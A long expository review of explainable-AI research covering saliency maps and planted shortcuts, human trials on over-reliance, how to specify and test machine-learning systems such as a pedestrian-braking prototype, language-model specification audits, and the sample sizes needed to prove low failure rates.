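A user who already suspects that the network relies on a particular cue can check whether the map highlights the cue's location. They can also test the network without a map, by removing the cue from some images and seeing whether the output changes. A user with no suspicion has a much harder task, because they have to recognise the cue from the map. This can be impossible if the cue is a blur or a tint, because a heat map shows which areas matter but not which property of those areas matters.

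The planted-cue study's results also may not apply to every explanation method. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may help detect unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing how well different types of explanation do so. Developers sometimes find real shortcuts by looking at explanations. But a developer who has trained only one network cannot compare networks that do and do not use a cue, as researchers can in planted-cue experiments.

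Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, planted three kinds of cue in one set of images. They placed pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and made one of these features predict the type of clothing:

- a coloured square in the upper-left corner
- the subject of the background photo
- a tint over the whole image

In the strongest version, the cue matched the correct label in 95% of the training images. To measure how much a network relied on the cue, Dembinsky and colleagues tested it on images with only the cue and on images with only the clothes. Networks trained with the coloured square did better on the square alone than on the clothes alone, even in the weakest version, where the square matched the label half the time.

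The maps could reveal this cue. Dembinsky and colleagues report that explanations of the original networks can be highly faithful because they point to the square. The square is also the easiest of the three cues to see on a map, because it always appears in the same place, away from the clothes.

### Comparing maps with experts' outlines

In medical imaging, researchers often compare a saliency map with an expert's outline of the signs of disease. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) applies this test to 11 networks and five explanation methods, using chest X-rays with signs of COVID-19, chest X-rays of pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and, for comparison, photos of pets.

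If the outline contains K pixels, their main measure takes the K highest-scoring pixels on the map and reports what share of them lie inside it. A random map would score roughly the share of the image that the outline covers, which gives a useful point of comparison:

| Images | Classification accuracy (AUC) | Highlighted pixels inside the outline | Expected from a random map |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.98–1.00 | 20–38% | about 18% |
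| Pets | 0.85–1.00 | 29–46% | about 30% |
| Pneumothorax X-rays | 0.77–0.87 | 0.9–3.3% | about 1.4% |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The networks therefore classified pneumothorax fairly well, but the maps overlapped with the outlines about as much as random maps would, or at best a little over twice as much. Cedro and Chlebus point out that the pneumothorax outlines are very small, so a map that is off by a few pixels can miss them completely.

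Larger networks did not reliably produce better maps. The maps from a vision transformer with 303 million parameters often scored below those from one with 86 million. Pretraining usually improved accuracy but did not consistently improve the maps.

Cedro and Chlebus also propose a measure that averages the share of the positive score inside the outline and the share of the negative score outside it. Grad-CAM has no negative scores, and they say its baseline is 0. But a flat map, with the same positive score everywhere, would score half the outline's share of the image, or about 0.15 for the pets. Grad-CAM scored between 0.155 and 0.225 on the pets, only slightly to moderately better than a flat map.

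A low overlap might mean that the maps are wrong, or that they correctly show a network using something outside the outline. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may rely on such cues. The overlap alone can't settle this:

| | Network uses the disease | Network uses something else |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful map | High overlap | Low overlap |
| Unfaithful map that highlights the disease anyway | High overlap | High overlap |
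| Unfaithful map that highlights other areas | Low overlap | Low overlap |

The expert's outline marks where the disease is, so a map's agreement with it measures plausibility, meaning how well the explanation matches what a person expects. It doesn't measure how well the map reflects what the network computes. If a network uses a spurious feature, a faithful map should get a low score, while an unfaithful map that omits the feature would get a high one. A hospital that chose its explanation method by this score could end up with the method that is worst at revealing shortcuts.

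### Training networks to produce better maps

Some developers use experts' outlines during training, an approach called explanation-guided learning. In its usual form, training minimises

classification error + λ × mismatch between the map and the outline

where λ sets how much the map matters. The hope is that a network whose maps highlight the right area will also use the right area.

Dembinsky and colleagues tested this on their images of clothes. Two of their training methods rewarded gradient maps that stayed within the clothes. Another method, called Sufficiency, added training images in which a plain background replaced everything except the clothes, and did not use maps. They then measured accuracy on images where the planted cue no longer predicted the label, and the share of each map's total score that fell on the clothes.

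| Training method | Best average gain in accuracy | Effect on the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding maps that stay within the clothes | 1.6 percentage points | up to 14 percentage points more of the score on the clothes |
| Adding images of the clothes alone | 4.8 percentage points | smaller gains |

So the training that most improved the maps did much less to change what the network relied on. Adding images of the clothes alone worked best against the coloured square and the strongly predictive backgrounds, which it removed completely. It worked less well against the tint, because the clothes were tinted too. Dembinsky and colleagues chose λ by accuracy on the same kind of test images they used to report the gains, so the gains for all the training methods may be slightly too high.

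The improvement in the maps also did not transfer well between explanation methods. It was clearest for the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, and weaker for LIME, SHAP and a method that covers patches of the image. This fits the idea that the training changed the network's gradients more than its behaviour.

Dembinsky and colleagues also measured faithfulness, by deleting pixels in the order of their scores and checking when the network changed its answer. When they combined all their training methods on the images with the strongly predictive square, the network became more accurate without the square, relied more on the clothes and produced maps that highlighted the clothes. But the maps became less faithful on this measure, probably because the network still relied partly on the square while the maps highlighted it less. A developer who checked only the maps would have thought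 the network had stopped relying on the square.

Results for a vision transformer were broadly similar, although it generally started out better and had less room to improve. Dembinsky and colleagues tested only image classifiers, but they expect the problem to matter increasingly for large language models, whose written reasons can persuade people without revealing what caused the answer.

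## Do explanations help people catch a model's mistakes?

An explanation can match the model perfectly and still fail to help, because the person reading it has to notice the model's mistake. Researchers test whether explanations help by running trials that compare people's decisions with and without them. Most of these trials report overall accuracy, which does not show how many of the model's mistakes people caught.

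Explanations can make people more accurate overall even as they catch fewer of a model's mistakes. Suppose a model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and people accept 85% of its answers, at the same rate whether the answers are right or wrong. People's own answers are then right 71% of the time. If explanations raise that acceptance rate to 95%, their accuracy rises to 77%, but the share of the model's mistakes they catch falls from 15% to 5%. To measure over-reliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, a trial therefore has to look separately at the cases the model got wrong.

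### Apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on this question with 3,800 crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. They all saw the same predictions, but only some also saw the model's coefficients. A linear model's coefficients describe it completely, so as an explanation they were necessarily faithful.

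The coefficients helped people predict the model's output, at least when the model used two features rather than eight. But on ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature model's coefficients followed its predictions no more closely than people with an eight-feature black box followed theirs. Following the predictions more closely would have helped, since the model was more accurate than the participants.

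One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its price was far too high. In the first two experiments, people who saw the coefficients corrected this price less than people who didn't, even though they could have worked out the error from the coefficients. The table gives approximate effect sizes in standard deviations, converted from the reported test statistics. A positive number means that people without the coefficients moved further from the model's price.

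| Experiment | Effect of hiding the coefficients |
|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 0.19 |
| 2. Prices scaled down to typical US levels | 0.34 |
| 3. Participants gave their own estimates before seeing the model | 0.01 (not significant) |
| 4. Two odd apartments, no warning | 0.37 and 0.35 |
| 4. Same apartments, with a warning about the odd layout | 0.00 and 0.17 (not significant) |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen, may also have contributed in the first two experiments, where participants guessed the model's prediction before giving their own price. People who knew the coefficients guessed well, so they had a high number on the screen when they gave their own price. People without the coefficients often assumed the model would allow for the odd layout,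 so they guessed lower.

The warning moved people's estimates away from the model's inflated price by about a third of a standard deviation. In practice, a system would have to detect unusual inputs before it could give such warnings. The coefficients still helped the researchers design apartments on which the model would fail. Information that distracts someone pricing an apartment may therefore help someone looking for faults in a model.

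Random assignment and large samples make this strong evidence about the people tested. But they were laypeople, and an estate agent might have noticed the three bathrooms immediately. They were also paid $1 to $2.50 regardless of how well they did.

### Clinicians with a biased model

Jabbour and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 2023 with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. After two cases without a model, each clinician saw three with a standard model's predictions and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Half the clinicians also saw image explanations.

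| Change from the unaided accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, explanations improved clinicians' accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial therefore cannot rule out that explanations recover more than half of the accuracy lost to the biased model, or that they add to the loss. But even at the top of that range, clinicians would be about four points less accurate than with no model at all.

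The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the biased models' explanations visibly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians still did not recover their accuracy, even though these explanations revealed the cue, unlike those in many planted-cue experiments.

Vignettes let researchers give every participant the same cases and decide in advance which ones the model will get wrong. On a ward, clinicians might catch more errors because they could examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague. But they might also catch fewer, because they would have less time and the model would probably be wrong less often, which would make them less suspicious.

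### Fraud analysts and data scientists

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations in conditions closer to ordinary work. Several of the researchers work for Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection. The team collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. Some of the reviews were of real transactions in a copy of Feedzai's review system. Participants saw one of eight versions of Shapley values or no explanation, in random order.

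None of the versions reliably improved accuracy. Three of them, including observational SHAP, raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 50% to 60%. Most of the others had small effects on confidence that could have been chance, although the paper's abstract says that explanations "consistently" increased it.

Rising confidence without rising accuracy suggests a risk of over-reliance, but the study does not report whether explanations changed how often people caught the model's errors. Its accuracy estimates are also imprecise. For someone who is right 80% of the time without explanations, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy with the best version runs from about 77% to 87%.

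Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also found that no automated score they tried predicted greater clarity or confidence. For example, Shapley values with a baseline of zero did best on a deletion test, but participants rated them the most confusing of the eight methods. The researchers see their results as consistent with earlier research on joint human and AI performance, including work by Bansal and colleagues.

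Data scientists, who know how models work, may not do much better. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues as evidence that practitioners often overlook whether an explanation is faithful and may choose one because the method is popular. Krishna and colleagues found something similar when they asked data scientists to choose between conflicting explanations.

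### What the trials show on average

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled results from 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI) in classification tasks. People given predictions with explanations performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no support, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people given predictions alone. That smaller difference means a random person with explanations would outperform a random person with only the predictions about 52.5% of the time.

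Most of the benefit therefore comes from the prediction. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found the same in one experiment with two real datasets. Predictions raised people's accuracy, and adding explanations did not raise it significantly further. Without a group that saw only predictions, the researchers would have credited the explanations with the whole gain.

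The pooled 0.09 may itself be too high:

| Risk of bias in the study | Effect of adding explanations to predictions |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

Leaving out the high-risk studies reduced the average to 0.07, which was not quite significant. Feature attributions had an average effect of 0.11 and counterfactuals −0.02, but the difference between types of explanation could easily be due to chance.

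*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a newer meta-analysis that adds new studies automatically, looks more favourable. It found that the gain from AI over unaided human performance was larger in studies where the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002). But those studies may also have had better models or different tasks. Haag compares people with and without explanations, which better isolates what explanations contribute.

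The same problem affects some results in medicine. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* includes 34 studies that measured clinical decisions. Of these, 23 reported better diagnostic performance and four found no significant change. In one of the 23, the accuracy of neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with help from an AI system that provided SmoothGrad maps. Some or all of that gain may have come from the system's predictions rather than the maps.

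The recent meta-analyses make it more certain that a model's predictions help people, but they don't show that explanations add much. They also average over cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong, so a small average gain could mean that people caught more errors or that they accepted more of a good model's answers, as in the example with 71% and 77%.

### When explanations do help

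Explanations can be useful in particular tasks even when their average effect is small. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier trials. In one, people tried to detect deceptive texts, and all three types of explanation reliably improved their performance. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and explanations helped little because people already knew almost everything in them. Most readers can already pick out the angry words in a review, but few know which words are common in fake reviews.

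Explanations can also help people decide when to let the model do the task. In two experiments reported in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts made predictions and could delegate each one to an AI system. Those who first received an explanation of how the system generally worked became better at judging their own ability, and they delegated more often and more effectively. This benefit does not involve finding a fault in a particular output.

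*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes a study in which clinicians received both correct and incorrect recommendations. Explanations improved a combined score for accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones. That score could have improved even if clinicians did not reject more of the incorrect ones.

Feedback may matter as well. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyses 74 studies of whether people and AI together outperform the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better when participants received explanations and learned the correct answers, but worse when they received explanations without feedback. This pattern comes from comparing different studies, so feedback may not be the cause. Plausibly, though, people need to see some outcomes before they can learn which explanations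 accompany mistakes.

### Over-reliance and confirmation

People may over-rely on a model because checking its answers takes effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos (2022) treats reliance as a choice in which people weigh that effort against the benefits of checking. In one experiment, participants chose between a fixed reward for working with only the AI's suggestion and a varying reward for working with the suggestion and an explanation. Their choices showed how much they valued the explanation. The theory predicts that people value explanations more when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to use. A list of feature scores is often hard to use, because checking it may take longer than doing the task unaided.

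People who do not check may still treat an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites experiments in which explanations could increase trust whatever they contained. It recommends requiring users to answer a question, such as why the system's advice might be wrong. This adds effort but makes it harder to accept an answer without thinking.

Whether an explanation seems to confirm a prediction depends on what the person already believes. A doctor who suspects pneumonia may take a highlighted patch of lung as support for that diagnosis. But some saliency methods produce nearly the same map for two different classes, so a map for heart failure might have looked just as convincing. The doctor may also find a reason to dismiss a map that highlights something irrelevant if the prediction agrees with their own view.

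The warnings about these effects are stronger than the clinical evidence for them. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, three of 11 studies of trust reported over-reliance or confirmation bias, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or clinicians were short of time. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a warning about confirmation bias from a study that also found explanations could help less experienced staff and make ambiguous cases easier to interpret.

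Researchers can separate the two mechanisms by recording each person's judgement before showing the model's output, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did in their third experiment. Over-reliance means giving up a correct answer to follow a wrong model, while confirmation means becoming more certain of a wrong answer because the explanation seems to support it. If researchers record only final answers, they see an error in both cases and can't tell which mechanism was involved.

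### How often researchers test explanations on people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues tried to count such tests. They found 18,254 papers that mentioned explainable AI or a similar term in the title or abstract. Only 253 also contained a phrase suggesting that people had taken part in an evaluation. The researchers read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original total, reported testing a method on people.

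The true share is probably higher, because the search looked for a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview", but not "study". It would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues note that even if they had missed nine out of ten relevant papers, the share would be only 7%. They also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, one in five of which had evaluated explanations with users.

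Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Many recruited students to test tools meant for doctors, pilots or security specialists. In many evaluations, participants only had to say whether they found the method explainable or preferred it to an obviously worse explanation, so the results could not show whether it helped anyone catch a mistake.

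## How can an opaque model be specified?

If explanations do little to help people catch a model's mistakes, someone has to test the model, and a test needs a specification to compare the results with. Writing one is difficult because developers use machine learning mainly for tasks they cannot reduce to rules. For example, nobody can write a formula for identifying a pedestrian from pixel values, although almost anyone can recognise one. Developers instead train a network on labelled images, and the trained network contains no readable rule to check against a requirement.

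Engineers who write conventional aircraft software must be able to trace each line of code to a requirement, and each requirement to code. In *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) point out that nobody can link a trained network's weights to particular requirements. Engineers therefore can't use tracing to show that the network does everything it should, or that it does nothing else. Their example is a network that finds runways in camera images. No text could describe every way a runway can look, so developers collect millions of images and hope these supply what the written requirements leave out. Vidot and colleagues suggest that explanations could restore some of the lost confidence, but post-hoc explanations are too often wrong or ambiguous to replace tracing.

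Specifiability is the extent to which a list of requirements can describe a system correctly and completely. The DEEL workgroup, which brings together AI researchers and certification experts from the aviation, car, rail and energy industries, counts it among eleven properties that would make machine-learning systems easier to certify. *DEEL AI Certification workgroup* (Pagetti, 2022) lists the other ten as explainability, data quality, robustness, repeatability, maintainability, auditability, verifiability, provability, resilience and monitorability. Several of these depend on specifiability, since a requirement has to be written before anyone can verify or prove that a system meets it.

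Some networks are easy to specify. The workgroup studied an aircraft collision-avoidance system that originally looked up its decisions in tables. If a network replaces the tables, engineers can check its answers against the originals. No such table exists for recognising pedestrians, and the word "pedestrian" is itself hard to define. "Someone travelling on foot" leaves out wheelchair users, while "a person" includes passengers in other cars. The network learns whatever the definition leaves open from its training images, so the images are in effect part of the specification, including any unintended patterns in them.

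### Six requirements for a braking system

A developer can specify how a whole system must behave even if they can't specify how its network should recognise pedestrians. For a camera system that brakes a car automatically for pedestrians, a usable specification would state the intended function and the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system has to work. It would also cover errors, properties that must always hold, data, and behaviour outside the domain.

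| Part of the specification | Requirement (all numbers are illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Intended function | When a pedestrian is in the car's path and less than 4 seconds away, the system starts braking within 0.3 seconds. "Pedestrian" means any person outside a vehicle, including wheelchair users. |
| Operational design domain | The system works at 10–70 km/h, in light above 10 lux and in rain of up to 8 mm an hour. |
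| Error targets | The system misses at most 1 in 1,000 pedestrians in every listed group, such as children, wheelchair users and road workers, and at most 1 in 5,000 when the car is going faster than 50 km/h. It brakes without cause at most once in 100,000 km. |
| Properties that must always hold | Changing the colour of a pedestrian's coat never changes the decision. Moving a pedestrian closer never cancels the braking. Changing every pixel by up to 1% moves the pedestrian's estimated position by at most 20 cm. |
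| Data | The training and test sets each show at least 500 people from every listed group, and nobody appears in both. Repeat checks confirm at least 99.5% of the labels. |
| Behaviour outside the domain | When speed, light or rain leaves the stated range, the system warns the driver within 1 second in at least 99% of tests. Inside the range, it wrongly treats at most 1 in 10,000 pedestrians in any group as unfamiliar. |

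*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes a complete specification for a similar system. SMIRK is a research prototype that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real car. It must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The developers identified two hazards. Missing a pedestrian is more severe, but the driver can still brake. Braking for no reason can also kill, and the driver cannot prevent it. A specification needs a separate limit for each hazard, because with a single accuracy figure a developer could reduce one hazard by increasing the other.

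SMIRK's narrow domain covers only single-lane rural roads in clear daylight at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. A narrow domain makes the system easier to test, but a real car would leave it more often. The car should also be able to measure the conditions that define the domain, or the system will not detect when it has left.

An error target must specify what is being counted, such as images or pedestrians. SMIRK's limits apply to single images. For example, the system may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m. If errors in successive images were independent, a system that missed 7% would miss five in a row less than twice in a million times (0.07⁵). But images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a system that gets one wrong is likely to get others wrong too. In the braking example, the target applies to pedestrians rather than images.

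SMIRK is also required to miss the pedestrian at most once in 99% of five-image sequences. In the final test, it missed the pedestrian more than once in 2.3% of sequences. The developers counted this as a pass because the limit in their results table is 3%, but it fails the written requirement.

### Properties that must always hold

An error target permits a small number of failures of any kind, while a property rules out one kind of failure on every input. The braking example uses three types of property:

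- Invariance means that a change which should not matter leaves the output the same: f(T(x)) = f(x), where T might recolour a coat.
- Monotonicity means that changing a feature in one direction never moves the output the wrong way. If two scenes differ only in how close the pedestrian is, the system brakes at least as hard in the closer one.
- Bounded response means that a small change in the input can have only a small effect: |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

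A tester can look for violations by comparing the outputs for two related images, without knowing the right answer for either. A bounded response also lets one test cover many inputs. If the system brakes when its score is above 0.5, a test image scores 0.9 and L is 4, then the decision can't change within a distance of (0.9 − 0.5)/4 = 0.1 from that image. Queries alone can't confirm L, so the developer has to build it into the network or prove it from the weights.

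It is harder to decide how much change the system should tolerate, since a white coat in falling snow is difficult even for people to see. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses human vision as the standard. If a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the system's either.

To find the limit, they showed pictures to about 2,000 people for 0.2 seconds each and asked whether each picture contained a car. Some pictures had added frost, blur, noise or other changes. They measured the size of each change as

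Δ = 1 − VIF

where VIF is a standard measure of how much visual information survives. Invisible changes and improvements count as zero. They then found the point at which people's accuracy fell significantly, which was 0.84 for frost. The resulting requirement is that a system's accuracy on pictures with frost up to 0.84 must be at least as high as on the originals. Another requirement compares the system's answers before and after the change, so it needs no correct labels.

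None of the 13 image classifiers they tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but the test was very strict. A model passed only if

measured drop in accuracy + 1.645 × standard error ≤ 0

A model that lost no accuracy would therefore fail the requirement about 95% of the time. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, lost only 0.45 percentage points (with a standard error of 0.61) when the researchers added noise, and it would have passed if the requirement had allowed a drop of 1.5 points. Some models trained on low-resolution pictures did worse, losing up to 8 points when the contrast changed. A specification of this kind should state how large a drop is acceptable.

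The car maker could use the same method by showing drivers brief clips of pedestrians in increasingly heavy rain. It would need its own experiment, because the thresholds depend on the task and the images. For frost, for example, the threshold was 0.84 on one set of images and 0.61 on another. Human vision is also only a minimum standard for a braking system, which is most useful when the driver has not seen the pedestrian.

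### Data and unfamiliar inputs

SMIRK's developers required their data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, and defined each requirement by specific conditions. For example, the images had to include pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 m, and the box marking each pedestrian could be at most 10% larger than necessary. The simulator offered only eight human figures, so every child was a boy and every road worker was a man. The developers kept the figures used in the final test out of the training data, so the network could not pass by memorising them.

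To avoid braking for other objects, SMIRK uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder usually rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so SMIRK ignores a detection if the rebuilt image differs too much from the original. This check reduced false detections from 0.21% of images to 0.015%, below the limit of 0.1%. It also raised misses within 50 m from 0.18% to 3.2%, still below the limit of 7%. The developers concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements.

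The results for separate groups in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* look worse. The autoencoder caused 2,762 extra misses, all within 50 m, and 2,546 of them involved one figure, a male construction worker. The simulator ran the same scenes for every figure, so he must have appeared in roughly 29,000 of the images within 50 m, and SMIRK missed him in about 9% of those. SMIRK would have failed if the 7% limit had applied to each group. The finished system also missed 22% of pedestrians at the edge of the picture.

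The construction worker was in SMIRK's domain but not in its training data. The written requirement was to reject false detections that do not resemble the training data, but a new kind of pedestrian may not resemble it either. A specification therefore has to limit how often the system rejects inputs it should handle, as the last requirement in the braking example does. Such rejections matter even more in SMIRK, which continues to ignore an object after rejecting it.

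### Turning the domain into a set of tests

An overall error rate means little unless the specification also states how often each situation occurs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so accuracy on photos taken there is 90.7%. Both testers' measurements are correct, but a promise of "90% accuracy" can't be checked until the customer and the developer agree on the mix of cats and dogs.

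His method turns a description of the domain into a probability model in four steps:

1. List everything that can appear in the domain, with its properties, and divide each property into classes, such as near, medium and far. This structured list is called an ontology.
2. Estimate how often each class occurs, and describe which properties depend on each other.
3. Use an algorithm to calculate a probability for every combination of classes.
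4. Draw combinations at random with those probabilities, and choose exact values within each class to make a test that can run.

Dependencies between conditions can greatly change how often they occur together. Suppose 10% of a car's encounters with pedestrians happen in rain, and 2% of all pedestrians have an open umbrella. If rain and umbrellas were independent, only 0.2% of encounters would involve both. If nine out of ten open umbrellas appear in rain, the share is 1.8%, and a test set built by assuming independence would contain far too few of these scenes.

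Wiesbrock recommends dividing the classes until the system is about equally likely to fail anywhere within a class. If the braking system misses people in dark coats more often than people in light coats at night, the class "pedestrian at night" is too broad. He admits that nobody can do this completely, but argues that even a rough model is better than none. Testers can also use a finished model to calculate how many tests a given target needs.

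For their simulated driving tests, SMIRK's developers instead divided the possible pedestrian scenes into 2,430 combinations, then picked 25 scenes that together included every pair of values. This finds faults efficiently, but it can't show how often the system would fail in use, because rare combinations may count as much as common ones.

Representative sampling, by contrast, can easily miss rare but dangerous situations. Testers can test these situations more often than they occur, then weight the results by how often each situation really occurs. They should also set a separate error target for each type of situation, so that they don't overlook failures in rare situations when results in common ones are good.

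The probabilities are another source of error, since many will be estimates. Wiesbrock shows how to model automatic trains, with tracks made of segments of varying length and curvature and signals at varying distances. He reports that rough probability models worked better than combinatorial testing in earlier experiments with a simple example. A simple example is limited evidence for a domain as varied as a city street. Writing the probabilities down at least lets a customer or regulator dispute them.

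### Equal scores, different models

A representative test measures how often a model fails, but models with the same failure rate can behave differently. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. In an extreme case, the functions a and a + 100(a − b) agree whenever a equals b, so held-out data in which a always equals b can't distinguish them.

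D'Amour and colleagues trained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records several times, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights. The models had equivalent scores on ordinary held-out data but differed on stress tests, which use inputs designed to check a particular behaviour. The researchers used three types, which match different requirements in the braking example:

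| Stress test | What testers compare | Braking example |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified | Performance in different groups | Misses among children and road workers |
| Shifted | Average performance on ordinary data and on data that differs in a known way | Misses in dry weather and in rain |
| Contrastive | Outputs for altered versions of one input | One scene with coats of different colours |

Variation between models can help a developer find the cause of a failure. If every retrained network fails the same stress test in the same way, the training data may be rewarding the wrong behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors drew around suspicious spots. If some networks pass and others fail, training can produce a good solution from the data but doesn't do so reliably. The developer could then add training examples or constraints that favour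 the right behaviour, and D'Amour and colleagues suggest that this need not reduce ordinary accuracy.

Underspecification also means that test results apply only to the trained network that was tested, not to the procedure that produced it. If the car maker retrains its network with the same code and images but a new random seed, it has to repeat the tests. Each requirement rules out some of the networks that would otherwise score equally well. Two networks could still meet all six requirements and respond differently to a situation nobody thought to specify, such as a person carrying a large mirror.

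### Written specifications for language models

A general-purpose language model accepts any text, so nobody can list all its possible inputs or say how often each kind of request will occur. Developers instead publish documents that describe how their models should behave. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) introduces an automated audit of whether models follow these documents. The audit extracts individual statements from a developer's document, generates prompts to test each one, and uses a model from the same developer to judge the responses.

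Ahmed and colleagues applied the audit to 16 models from six developers, using more than 100 statements, and found gaps in compliance. They regard the audit as a minimum test, since a model should at least satisfy its developer's specification when that developer's own judge evaluates it.

A good result would be harder to interpret. A model and a judge from the same developer may misread a statement in the same way, and the audit would count a wrong answer as correct. The judge's errors also affect the measured violation rate. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of its responses, and the judge detects 90% of these violations but wrongly flags 3% of acceptable responses. The audit would report a violation rate of about 4.7%, and most of the reported violations would be false. People would have to check a sample of the judge's decisions to discover this.

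An audit that generates prompts to test particular rules can find violations, but the violation rate it measures may be far from the rate in ordinary use. A developer could estimate the ordinary rate from a sample of real conversations, although the mix of conversations would change as people found new uses for the model.

The wording of the document also limits what anyone can check. A program can usually verify that a model answers in the language of the question, but two careful judges may disagree about whether an answer is respectful. Statements can also conflict, such as when a model should both follow the user's instructions and avoid causing offence. Unless the document gives their order of priority, a tester can't tell whether a response that satisfies only one of them is a failure.

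A company that uses a language model for one job can specify it much more precisely. For a service that answers questions about bus times, the domain might be questions in three languages about routes in one city. The timetable supplies the right answers, so the company can set error targets, with a stricter one for the last bus of the night because a wrong answer could leave someone stranded. It can also require the service to give the same answer when a passenger rephrases a question or misspells a stop, and to pass questions outside this domain to staff.

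## How much can testing prove?

One requirement in the braking example was that the system miss at most 1 in 1,000 pedestrians in every group. Testers can't try the system on every pedestrian, so they have to infer its failure rate from a sample. A short calculation gives the required sample size, which is impractically large for the strictest safety targets.

### Tests without a failure

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of inputs, and testers draw n inputs independently from the conditions of use. The chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is at most 5%, a clean result would be surprising unless the true rate is below p. Testers can then claim a rate below p with 95% confidence. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05 gives

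n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

which is about 3/p when p is small.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 14,978 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

A single failure raises the required number of tests from 2,995 to about 4,740, and two raise it to about 6,290. Testers have to set the number of tests and permitted failures in advance. If they keep testing until the result looks good enough, they will pass bad systems more than 5% of the time.

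Even a properly planned test, which requires 2,995 trials without a failure, passes one in twenty systems whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000. A developer who submits 20 such systems has a 64% chance that at least one passes. The test also rejects many good systems. One that fails 1 in 2,000 times, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing. To have a 90% chance, a system must fail no more than about 1 in 28,000 times.

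In the braking example, the test set had to include at least 500 people from every listed group. If the system detected all 500 road workers, testers could claim only that it misses fewer than about 6 in 1,000, so 500 people are too few to show that it meets the error target. Using ten images of each road worker would not solve this, because images of the same person are not independent tests.

### One failure in a billion hours

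In aviation, the permitted rate for the most critical functions is one failure in a billion hours. Showing this by testing would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need 340 years.

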